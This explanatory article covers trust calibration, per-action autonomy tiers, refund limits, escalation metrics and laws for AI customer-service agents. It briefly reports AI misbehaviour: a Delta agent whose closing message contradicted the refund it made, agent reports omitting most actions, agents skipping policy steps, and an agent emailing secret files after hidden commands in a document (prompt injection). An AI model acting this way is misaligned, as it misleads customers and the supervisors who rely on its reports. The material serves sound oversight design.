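# Trust calibration for AI customer-service agents: setting autonomy, oversight and escalation reports

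## Customer-service agents, their supervisors and calibrated trust

A customer-service agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers by text or voice and can act in the company's systems, such as by looking up an order, changing an address or paying a refund. The industry also uses "agent" in an older sense, for the human employee who answers the phone. Below, "agent" always means the software, and "representative" means an employee who serves customers.

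Earlier chatbots sorted questions and gave prepared answers. The newer systems use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and compose their own replies, and companies keep expanding what these systems can access and do. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff*, a 2026 trade-press article, describes the usual progression from answering questions to viewing a customer's account to making changes in it, and each step adds both value and risk.

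A supervisor at the company is accountable for what the AI agent does, and decides or advises how much it may do alone. Trust calibration means matching how much a person relies on the agent to how reliable it is for the kind of case at hand.

### One contact, step by step

The running example is an invented retailer. Its agent handles 20,000 contacts a month by chat and phone, and can answer questions, look up orders, change addresses, pay refunds and close accounts. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and she wants her $60 back.

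The agent has to interpret a message before it can act on it. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, the software vendor's account of its own agent, Fin, describes how the software screens out requests that the agent should not take, rewords vague messages so that the model can search on them, and checks whether the company has set a fixed procedure for the topic, such as a complaint.

Next the agent gathers facts using tools, which are functions in the company's software that it can run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how researchers test such agents, describes the setting as a conversation, a set of tools, a database of customers and orders, and a written policy that governs what the agent may do. For the lamp, one tool returns the order record, and the policy allows a refund for damage if the customer sends a photo, so the agent asks for one.

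*DRIP-R* (2026), a test built on ambiguous retail policies, models the whole contact as a loop in which the agent can send a message, call a read tool or call a write tool, and then the customer answers. Only write tools change the company's records, for example by issuing a refund. Phone calls have the same structure. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the agent speaks with a simulated caller while its tools run against a live database of card accounts.

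An agent can also cost the company money just by giving a customer wrong information. Air Canada's website chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not permit. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha recount in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot, not the company, was responsible for what it had told him. The tribunal disagreed in 2024, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded the passenger CAD 650.88.

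Fin's software then compares a draft reply with the customer's question and the company's own content. If the draft fails a safety check, the case goes to a person, which is called an escalation. Otherwise the agent closes the contact with a message that the $60 is on its way. The software, not the agent, records every tool call and its result in the action log.

An agent's closing message can contradict the record. *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports one passenger's posted account of this happening in August 2026. She asked Delta Air Lines' AI Concierge to cancel her outbound flight and leave the return alone. The chat confirmed that her return was still booked, but the refund record listed both flights and a refund of all 32,400 miles. The blog guesses that the message described what she had asked for and that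 nobody had linked it to what the reservation system had done.

### Representatives and supervisors

If the photo of the lamp is blurred and the agent escalates, the representative who picks up the case needs to know what the customer wants, what the agent has already done and what remains to finish it. She doesn't need to know for this whether the agent usually handles broken lamps well.

The supervisor's main concern is how often the agent gets refund requests wrong, and which ones. The lamp is one of about 2,000 such requests a month, so he learns very little from a good outcome on it. If the agent mishandles 3 refunds in 100 and he reviews 20 at random, he has a better than even chance of seeing no mistake.

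Often the same person serves customers and supervises an AI agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, in August 2024. Some supervised an agent in chats about standard problems while serving customers with non-standard problems themselves. Each supervised chat had one designated worker, who could watch it on a dedicated screen and take it over. Because people could not watch everything, Alibaba added software that flagged chats at risk of failing. The average chat in the study lasted 462 seconds, and a worker whose own customers are waiting has little of that time to spare for watching the agent's chats.

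### Trust and trustworthiness

The theory of how people come to rely on machines predates language models. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, draws on work about autopilots, factory controllers and ships. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or taking the controls. Trustworthiness is what the machine can actually do, and trust is calibrated when it matches those capabilities.

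People over-rely on a machine when they trust it beyond its capabilities, and under-rely on it when they trust it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-relied on its navigation system. They did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators under-relied on automated controllers by rejecting them, and lost much of the controllers' benefit. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. By contrast, Intercom tells companies on its Fin page that they can "always trust Fin's answers".

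A supervisor can also hold the right level of trust for the wrong reason. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), automation researchers consider trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A supervisor might expect the agent to get 97% of refunds right because a sales brochure gave that figure, and the figure might happen to be true. But her expectation doesn't depend on the agent's performance, so it will stay at 97% even if the next software update changes the agent's accuracy.

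Relying on an agent doesn't prove that someone trusts it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists other reasons people rely on a system, including saving time and reducing workload. Lee and See cite experiments in which operators who had other tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable system tended to miss its failures, while operators who only monitored it detected almost all of them. Taobao's supervisors also had other tasks. They earned the same for a standard chat whether they or the agent finished it, so those who left the agent alone may have been busy rather than trusting it.

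Researchers therefore examine separately how people respond to correct and incorrect output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers who use AI, reduces appropriate reliance to how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A supervisor who approves everything scores perfectly on the first rate and zero on the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly points out that people who perform well with an accurate system may merely be complying with it.

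Whether people more often rely on AI too little or too much depends on the setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that people missed a chance to use the AI's help in 3.9% of opportunities and followed it into error in 1.7%. The questions were quiz-style, with no angry customers or money at stake, so the proportions may not carry over to refunds.

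Confidence calibration, unlike trust calibration, concerns only the agent and not its supervisor. It is how closely the agent's stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence in each of 200 refund decisions. If 180 of them prove correct, its confidence is calibrated. If only 150 do, it is overconfident, because it was right 75% of the time.

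If an AI customer-service agent gets 3 refunds in 100 wrong, a supervisor who expects 1 error in 100 and checks no refunds overtrusts it. A supervisor who expects 20 errors in 100 and repeats every decision by hand distrusts it. A supervisor who has checked enough refunds to expect 3 errors in 100, and acts accordingly, has calibrated trust.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated when its supervisor's trust is not, and the reverse is also possible. If an agent assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 decisions and gets 70 right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor who approves all 100 without checking lets 30 errors through. If an agent assigns 99% confidence to every decision, its scores don't help identify its mistakes, but a supervisor who knows its error rate from checking its work can still trust it the right amount. The link between the two kinds of calibration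 matters most when a company bases rules on the agent's confidence. Fin, for example, asks the customer to clarify when its certainty about its output is below a set level, and this rule works only as well as that certainty matches how often Fin is right.

### What each error costs the retailer

The retailer's contacts divide as follows. The error shares are assumed values for what a perfect audit would find if the agent handled every contact alone. The supervisors do not know these shares.

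| Kind of request | Contacts a month | Share the agent gets wrong | Wrong contacts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and policy questions | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Order lookups | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Refunds | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Address changes | 1,600 | 1% | 16 |
| Account closures | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| All | 20,000 | 1.4% | 276 |

The agent is right 98.6% of the time overall, but a supervisor who trusted it that much on every task would trust it far too much on account closures. The remedy is what Lee and See call functional specificity, trust that follows the capabilities of particular functions instead of the whole system. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, applies the same approach to testing by splitting a contact into tasks with separate targets, such as 100% accuracy for price quotes and 95% for recognizing when a person should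 take over.

Four supervisors are responsible for the retailer's agent. They also take over escalated cases, which leaves each of them about 30 hours a month to check the agent's work, or about 120 hours in total.

Suppose the supervisors over-rely on the AI agent and leave its refunds unchecked. Sixty go wrong every month, and if each pays out $60 that the policy did not allow, the retailer loses $3,600, which it could absorb. But customers seldom complain about receiving money they were not due, so if a change to the returns policy doubled the error rate, the supervisors would not hear about it. View from the Wing also points out that a defective AI workflow can damage thousands of reservations in the same way, whereas a bad human agent damages one at a time.

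Supervisors can start to under-rely on an agent after a single bad refund. Lee and See found that a machine's worst behavior tends to determine how much people trust it, and that poor early reliability depresses trust even after the machine improves. If the supervisors then recheck every refund themselves, at four minutes each, 2,000 refunds take 133 hours, which is more time than they have. At $30 an hour, the second check costs $4,000 and saves at most $3,600. It also makes 1,940 customers wait for a refund that was already correct. And it leaves no time to check the 400 account closures, which would take 27 hours, even though 40 customers a month lose accounts they meant to keep. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, a report on Delta's plans for automated rebooking, notes the same problem in air travel, where having people approve an agent's decisions can recreate the bottleneck that airlines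 hoped to remove.

Some wrong refunds are therefore worth tolerating, but most wrong closures are not, so companies set a separate autonomy level for each kind of action. The autonomy level is how far the agent may go before a person must step in.

### What the supervisors can see

All of this assumes that supervisors know the error shares, which are hard to find out. Companies have traditionally checked only a small share of their customer contacts. Jacobs (2026), in *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late*, an industry analyst's column, recalls a norm of 2%, or a handful of calls per representative per month. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) puts the usual share below 5%. *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports firmer figures from an American 911 service, where staff reviewed 3.32% of calls and spent 11.5 minutes on each review.

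The pace for emergency calls is only a rough guide to the retailer's contacts. At 11.5 minutes each, its supervisors could review 626 contacts in their 120 hours, or 3.1%. A random sample of that size would include about 63 refunds, perhaps two of them wrong, and 13 account closures, perhaps one of them wrong. Reviewing every contact would take some 3,800 hours a month, the work of 24 full-time people. Vendors now sell software that grades every conversation, which gives supervisors a complete count but makes them rely on a second AI system.

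Lee and See write that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. They expected people to learn about a machine mostly from a display whose contents a human designer had chosen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that this arrangement doesn't hold for language-model agents, because the same process does the work and writes the account of it. They studied coding agents, whose closing reports mentioned about one in eleven of the actions taken.

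The retailer's supervisors are in much the same position. They mostly see the agent's closing messages, its case notes and the summaries it attaches to escalated cases. A supervisor who saw only the Delta chat would have counted it as solved. The action log would show that it wasn't, but only if he opened it, which is part of those 11.5 minutes. For the other 19,374 contacts a month, apart from those a representative takes over, he has only the agent's own account.

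## Setting the agent's autonomy action by action

Because the retailer's supervisors see so little of the agent's work directly, they have to decide beforehand what it may do on its own. A single autonomy level strict enough to protect the 400 account closures would also involve a person in 7,000 order lookups, and one that suits lookups would let the agent close accounts alone.

Researchers faced the same problem in cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), split a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 a person does everything, at level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the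 person. For the broken lamp, the agent could find the order and compare the photo with the returns policy at a high level of automation, but wait for a person's approval, as in level 5, before paying the $60.

To choose a level, the three researchers first consider how automation affects the people who work with it, such as whether they become complacent or lose their skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

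### Five tiers and four axes

Recent proposals for AI agents use fewer levels and focus more on what happens when the agent gets stuck. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, borrows its scale from the standards for self-driving cars. It proposes a document, the Agent Reliability Profile, in which a bank states what an agent may do and gives evidence that the agent stays within those bounds. Its authors include a former acting head of a US bank regulator and an employee of Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. The customer-service examples in the last column below are not from the draft.

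| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | Nobody needs to, because a person is doing the task | Suggests a reply for a representative to send |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The same person | Drafts one email on request |
| T2 | Works through a task of several steps, but a person approves every action that matters and sees exactly what it will affect | The person, who follows the task throughout | Prepares a refund for a supervisor to approve |
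| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a set trigger | A person, after a handoff | Pays small refunds and hands over when the photo is unclear |
| T4 | Acts within fixed bounds without approval, while software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person hears about it afterwards | Looks up orders and has no means of changing them |

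An agent with no written bounds gets the status U, for unprofiled. The company must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

Hsu and colleagues think a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human backup, because safety at T3 depends on whoever receives the case, and people monitor reliable machines poorly. They also assign tiers based on evidence rather than settings. An agent is at T2 only if the approval log shows people taking time over requests, editing some and rejecting others. If supervisors approve by reflex, a habit known as approval fatigue, the agent is effectively at T3.

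The tier is one of four axes. Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a deployment D, meaning one model with its particular settings, tools and permissions, as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the tier. O is the operational design domain, the setting in which the company means the agent to work, including the kinds of customer and the data. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take, and together form one axis. C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs. For the retailer, a statement might be "The agent reliably handles refunds at T3, for customers whose order has arrived, with permission to read orders and pay refunds but not to change prices, under a spending cap and a full log." A test can prove this false, for instance if the agent's login also lets it change prices.

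Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record has no side effects, an internal note is reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible. A high autonomy tier can therefore go with a low-risk action class. Judged by action class alone, an agent that reads records with no supervision is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

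The draft gives each deployment a single tier, so the retailer would have to use the same tier for lookups and closures. The retailer can instead keep the four axes and set them separately for each action. This departs from the draft, which is an untested proposal for banks. One open question in the draft is how consistently different reviewers would assign the same agent to a tier.

### Rating the retailer's five actions

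The supervisors start by listing everything the agent can do, including actions its login allows but nobody intends it to take. They rate each action on how much harm one error would do, whether they can undo it, how soon someone would notice an error and how easily a person could check the action. Then they assign each action a tier and write down what the agent must never do.

| Action | Cost of one error | Can the retailer undo it? | When an error shows | How a person can check |
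|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Usually a return; more if the retailer has to honor a wrong promise | Partly: the customer may already have acted on the answer | Weeks later, if the customer complains | Compare the answer with the published policy |
| Look up an order | A misinformed customer; a privacy breach if the order is someone else's | Yes for wrong information, no for a breach | Within days | Compare the answer with the order record |
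| Pay a refund | $60 on average | Rarely | Often never | Four minutes with the order, photo and policy |
| Change an address | A lost parcel, about $60; more if a thief is taking over the account | Yes, until the next parcel leaves | At the next delivery | Poorly: the chat does not show who is typing |
| Close an account | The customer's history, points and future orders | No | When the customer next tries to sign in | Four minutes to see whether the customer asked for it |

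The ratings do not add up to a score, because one bad rating can be enough to determine how much autonomy the agent gets for an action. For example, nobody can reopen a closed account, and the customer may not notice the closure for months, so closures have to be checked beforehand and go to T2.

For address changes, a supervisor's approval adds no protection. The main risk is a thief posing as the customer, and a supervisor reading the chat can't tell who wrote it any better than the agent can. A code sent to the phone number on file is a better check and takes no staff time. With that check in place, the agent can work at T3 and hand over to a person when a parcel is already on its way or someone has just reset the password.

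An agent that answers customers directly goes beyond T0, even though it changes nothing in the company's records, because at T0 a person would send the reply. Sending an answer is hard to reverse, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misstated the fare rules.

| Action | Tier | What the agent may do alone | When a person steps in | What the agent must never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | T3 | Answer from published pages | The agent finds no page that covers the question | Promise money, discounts or exceptions |
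| Look up an order | T4 | Read the signed-in customer's orders | Afterwards, if lookups start to fail | Read another customer's orders |
| Refund up to $65 | T3 | Pay it | The photo is unclear, or the customer's refunds pass $65 in 30 days | Pay to a different card |
| Refund above $65 | T2 | Prepare it | A supervisor approves each one | Pay before approval |
| Change an address | T3 | Change it once the customer enters the code | A parcel is on its way, or the password is new | Change the phone number in the same contact |
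| Close an account | T2 | Gather the request and check for open orders | A supervisor approves each one | Close an account with an open order |

Before the agent changes an address or asks a supervisor to approve a closure, it should also tell the customer what will happen and get a clear yes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which scores voice agents, counts it as a policy violation when an agent makes a refund, cancellation or account change without a clear sign that the customer wants that specific action.

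In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025) studied three service platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and described six ways to divide work between people and AI. They choose among these using similar ratings of task complexity, risk, system reliability and reviewer workload. Mandatory approval takes the most attention per case, so they recommend it for low-volume queues, which fits 400 closures a month. They would let an agent act without oversight only if it is more than 95% accurate and its errors are cheap and easy to reverse. The retailer's agent gets 97% of refunds right, but a refund can be for $5 or $500, and an accuracy threshold doesn't reflect that difference.

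### Deriving the refund limit

A refund limit follows from comparing the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Let p be the probability that a refund is wrong, q the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer catches, c the cost of one check and a the amount. The check prevents an expected loss of p × q × a, so it pays for itself when the amount exceeds

a* = c / (p × q)

A four-minute check at $30 an hour costs $2. Suppose a trial on past contacts suggests that 3% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and suppose for now that reviewers catch every error. Then a* is $2 / 0.03, or about $67. The supervisors round down and set the limit at $65.

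Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 monthly refunds are for $65 or less and average $35, while the other 400 average $160.

| Refunds | Number a month | Wrong ones | Loss if nobody checks | Time to check all | Cost to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $65 | 1,600 | 48 | $1,680 | 107 hours | $3,200 |
| Above $65 | 400 | 12 | $1,920 | 27 hours | $800 |

Checking the large refunds costs $800 and saves up to $1,920. Checking the small ones costs almost twice what it could save. With the 400 closures, the supervisors now approve 800 actions a month, which takes about 53 of their 120 hours and leaves 67 for auditing everything else.

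The $65 limit depends on estimates that may be wrong. If the true error share is 6%, the break-even amount falls to $33, and if it is 1.5%, it rises to $133. If the error estimate is right but reviewers catch only four in five wrong refunds, the break-even amount is $83. The agent may also make more mistakes on expensive orders than on cheap ones, and dishonest customers who learn the limit will claim $64. Supervisors can guard against repeated small claims by applying the limit to each customer's total over 30 days, as the table does.

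The expected-loss calculation also relies on errors arriving one at a time, but a faulty update could make the agent approve every request. So the retailer needs a second cap, on the total refunded automatically each day. Small refunds come to about $1,870 on a normal day. If the software stops automatic refunds once they reach $4,000, the worst day costs the retailer about twice its usual payout, and the cap still leaves room for a busy day of legitimate requests.

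The same formula covers the other actions. If 10% of account closures are wrong, a $2 check pays for itself when a lost account costs the retailer more than $20, which is very likely. If 1% of address changes are wrong, the check pays for itself only when an error costs more than $200.

### Limits in software and limits in instructions

The retailer can impose the $65 limit by writing "do not refund more than $65 without approval" into the agent's instructions, which the language model reads before each conversation. Or it can program the refund tool to reject any larger refund that a supervisor hasn't approved. An instruction may fail if the agent misreads the order, forgets the rule or gives in to a persuasive customer, but the tool will still reject the refund.

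Agents break written instructions often enough to matter. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) measured how often coding agents obey the written rules that programmers give them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78% of the time and conditional ones 64%. A refund limit is a conditional rule, since it applies only above a certain amount. Adding a reason to a direct instruction did not help that model. In two other combinations of model and software, agents followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions, which is a concern for any list of things an agent must never do. Coding rules concern matters such as style and file layout, so the rates for refunds may differ.

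An agent can also read a policy and then skip part of it. In a customer-service test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the policy required the agent to offer an unhappy customer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declined, one 50% credit. Across three set-ups, the agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials but offered the credit in only 14 to 20 of them.

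Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested both kinds of limit together. They built a monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls against formal rules before it runs. The monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. They ran three leading models four times on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with a simulated customer. Every agent had the full policy in its instructions, and half of the runs also had the monitor.

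The researchers measured how often an agent succeeded on all four attempts at a task, which matters to a company whose customers keep bringing the same problem. The monitor raised this rate from 58.0% to 67.3% for the airline and from 71.9% to 74.6% for the retailer. The gain was largest on tasks where the monitor had blocked something, at 45.5 percentage points for the airline and 18.1 for the retailer. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse on the airline tasks with the monitor. The monitor added under 7% to the average running time and under 4% to the cost, so neither is a good reason to rely on instructions alone.

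The difference is largest when someone attacks the agent. In another of their tests, a document contained hidden commands to email secret files to an outsider. Despite instructions against leaking data, the agent sent the files in all five trials without the monitor and in none with it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, and five trials are few, but a customer's message or an uploaded file can carry the same kind of command.

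Software enforces the rules that people wrote, including the mistaken ones. It is reliable when a rule depends on the company's records, such as the card that paid for an order. When a rule depends on why the customer is cancelling, the software has to interpret the conversation and can get it wrong. A check that runs before an action also can't enforce a step that the agent has to take afterwards. *PolicyGuide* (2026) gives the example of a telecom policy that requires the agent always to verify, after a customer pays an overdue bill, that the bill's status has changed to paid.

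A check on tools doesn't cover what the agent says. When Palumbo and colleagues tested their monitor on a larger set of attacks, the few that still succeeded worked through the agent's final written reply. The retailer's software can enforce five of the six prohibitions in its table. The sixth, a ban on promising money, discounts or exceptions, depends on the agent's instructions and on whatever check the company runs on the agent's replies.

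### What the law requires

That sixth prohibition matters legally. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 bereavement fare case, was decided on negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone wrong information without taking reasonable care. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning does not depend on any special law about AI.

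National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that consumer rules the city proposed on 20 October 2026 would prevent businesses from escaping responsibility for unlawful conduct by blaming it on technology.

The second duty is disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to customer-service agents since 2 August 2026, requires suppliers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. In the United States, the duty depends on the state. According to Wiley Rein's *AI Chatbots* (2025), Utah requires businesses in general to disclose generative AI when a customer clearly asks. California will require a notice wherever a reasonable person would likely mistake the chatbot for a human. A company that serves several places can satisfy most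 of these rules by having its software open every chat and call with the notice, rather than relying on the agent to give it.

The newest laws require companies to let customers reach a person. Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), the official gazette, covers providers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms, as well as other companies with at least 250 employees, annual sales above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Companies may not use automated systems as their only customer-service channel, and customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in the contact. Companies must answer 95% of these requests, on average, in under three minutes. Customers dissatisfied with the representative can ask for a human supervisor, who must take over in the same contact or, if that takes longer than three minutes, call back the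 same working day. The law's preamble mentions six months to adapt, but *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide by the certification company Kiwa, gives a deadline of 28 December 2026.

California's governor signed a similar law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that serve Californians, wherever they are based. During business hours, they must offer a simple way to ask for a person, then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment time within one business day. Public authorities can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but they may be able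 to cite a violation in a claim under the state's unfair-competition law. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* adds that companies with no phone line at the start of 2026 don't have to create one.

New York City's rule, still a proposal, would require businesses to offer a one-step transfer to a person, such as a button or a voice command, or instructions for reaching one if nobody is available. They would have to keep records of these contacts for at least three years. Fines would run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third within two years, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) lists 18 December 2026 for both the public hearing and the comment deadline.

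Congress has done less. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two senators introduced in July 2025, would make call centers disclose the use of AI and transfer callers to a US call center on request. *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, lists the bill's last action as referral to a Senate committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

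Suppose the retailer takes in $200 million a year. California's access rule would not apply to it, Spain's would if it sold there, and New York City's might, because the proposal could cover businesses outside the city that serve its residents. None of these rules forbids an agent to pay refunds or close accounts, but the agent may not talk a customer out of speaking to a person. The safest design is a button that the software shows throughout the chat and that works whatever the agent says.

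### How wide should autonomy be?

Supporters of wide autonomy argue that it is faster, costs less and makes better use of people. *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a future in which human customer service is "totally, totally gone". Most of the industry makes more modest claims. An executive quoted in Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans’ Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service* wants AI to improve self-service for customers who like it, so that representatives can give "better, more personalized support for those who need it".

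A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, also objected to the rules on access, warning that fixed time limits would rush representatives into errors and weaken data security. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation called an earlier version of the bill, which had a five-minute limit, too rigid.

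Supporters of narrow autonomy first point to customers who get stuck with an AI agent. Mayor Zohran Mamdani of New York says that companies that force people through endless loops of AI answers steal their time, money and patience. A California State Assembly committee analysis borrows the phrase "chatbot purgatory" and finds it especially harmful in urgent or sensitive matters, such as disputed debts and healthcare. Supporters also cite jobs. The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the California bill, and the two senators hope to protect about three million call-center workers.

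Giving the agent autonomy could save a lot of money, but mostly on the actions that carry the least risk. If a representative handles one contact at a time and spends 462 seconds on each, the average chat length in the Taobao study, the retailer's 20,000 monthly contacts would take 2,567 hours and cost $77,000 at $30 an hour. Four-fifths of that cost comes from questions and order lookups, where the agent changes no records.

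Approving all of the other 4,000 contacts would take supervisors 267 hours, more than twice the time they have. The tiers in the table remove 3,200 of those approvals, which saves $6,400 in labor. The resulting errors cost the retailer about $1,680 in wrong small refunds and, at $60 each, $960 in parcels sent to wrong addresses. That leaves it about $3,760 ahead, and 3,200 customers don't have to wait. Removing the last 800 approvals as well would save only $1,600, while wrong refunds would cost $1,920 and 40 customers would lose their accounts. These assumed figures favor wide autonomy for small refunds and address changes and narrow autonomy for closures and large refunds.

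AI can also save labor without acting alone. Wulf and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average when an AI suggested replies during chats. This is T0 work. A company that isn't ready to let its agent close accounts could still use the agent to prepare closures faster.

Handing a case to a person doesn't always give a better result either. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, asks whether representatives will solve customers' problems if they have to follow scripts or lack the authority to act. If the retailer's agent can pay $65 and the representative who takes over can't approve $160, the customer waits for the representative and then for a supervisor. The retailer should set its representatives' limits at the same time as the agent's, and make them higher.

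## Measuring the agent's accuracy and judgement

The retailer's tiers and its $65 refund limit are based on assumed error shares, such as 3% for refunds and 10% for account closures. The supervisors have to decide what counts as an error before they can replace these assumptions with measurements.

Accuracy means the agent gives the right facts, takes the right action and follows the policy. Judgement means it asks, refuses or escalates when it should. The broken lamp case can test either one, depending on what the customer says and sends.

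| What happens | What the agent should do | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| The photo clearly shows a broken lamp | Refund $60 to the card that paid for it | Accuracy |
| The customer bought two lamps and doesn't say which one broke | Ask her | Judgement |
| The customer mentions that she dropped the lamp herself | Refuse and explain the policy | Judgement |
| The photo is too blurred to show any damage | Escalate | Judgement |

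To score accuracy, a checker compares the agent's statements with the published policy and the order, and compares the company's records after the contact with what they should contain. The checker also has to read the action log and the chat, because a correct refund leaves the same record whether or not the agent asked for the required photo.

Judgement is harder to score, because a person has to read the contact and decide what the agent should have done. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents that work in company software, includes such cases. In one, a customer demands a full refund of a month's invoice after an outage, but the contract doesn't provide for one. The agent passes if it tells the customer this and fails if it promises the refund. In another, the company instructs the agent to say that engineers are working on a problem they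 have decided not to fix, so an agent that obeys misleads the customer.

An agent can also get the right result with poor judgement. If it guesses which of the two lamps broke and happens to be right, the records will contain no error. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, designed a test to prevent such guesses from succeeding. They took programming and database tasks that leading models could solve, removed essential details or made them vague, and gave the agents a way to ask a person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had every detail, and 39.3% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither kind of task is customer service, but the drop in scores is a good reason to score judgement separately from results.

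### Escalation precision and recall

Two figures describe how well an agent escalates:

precision = escalations that needed a person / all escalations

recall = escalations that needed a person / all contacts that needed a person

Suppose that 2,000 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly contacts need a person, not counting refunds and closures that only need a supervisor's approval. The agent escalates 2,400 contacts, of which 1,800 need a person, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. The 600 unnecessary escalations cost about $2,300 in representatives' time if each takes as long as the average chat on Taobao. The 200 missed escalations leave customers with an agent that can't help them.

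The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well the agent judges when to escalate. The retailer's agent decides correctly in 96% of contacts, but an agent that never escalated would score 90%. Trinh and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps in a task by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5% on this measure. The retailer's agent would score 82%. However, the measure treats missed and unnecessary escalations as equally bad, and a missed account thief costs far more than an unnecessary handover, so the supervisors should track the two errors separately.

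Measuring precision takes little work, because the representative who receives a case can mark whether it needed escalation. To measure recall, someone has to search the 17,600 contacts that the agent kept for the 200 it should have escalated.

### Tests with simulated customers

Before launch, developers commonly test an agent on customers simulated by a language model. The best-known tests are the τ-bench family from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer test of voice agents, the first version in 2024 covered a retailer and an airline. A 2025 version added a telecom company, whose simulated customers have tools of their own. Success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when the agents had to guide a customer through a task instead of doing it themselves.

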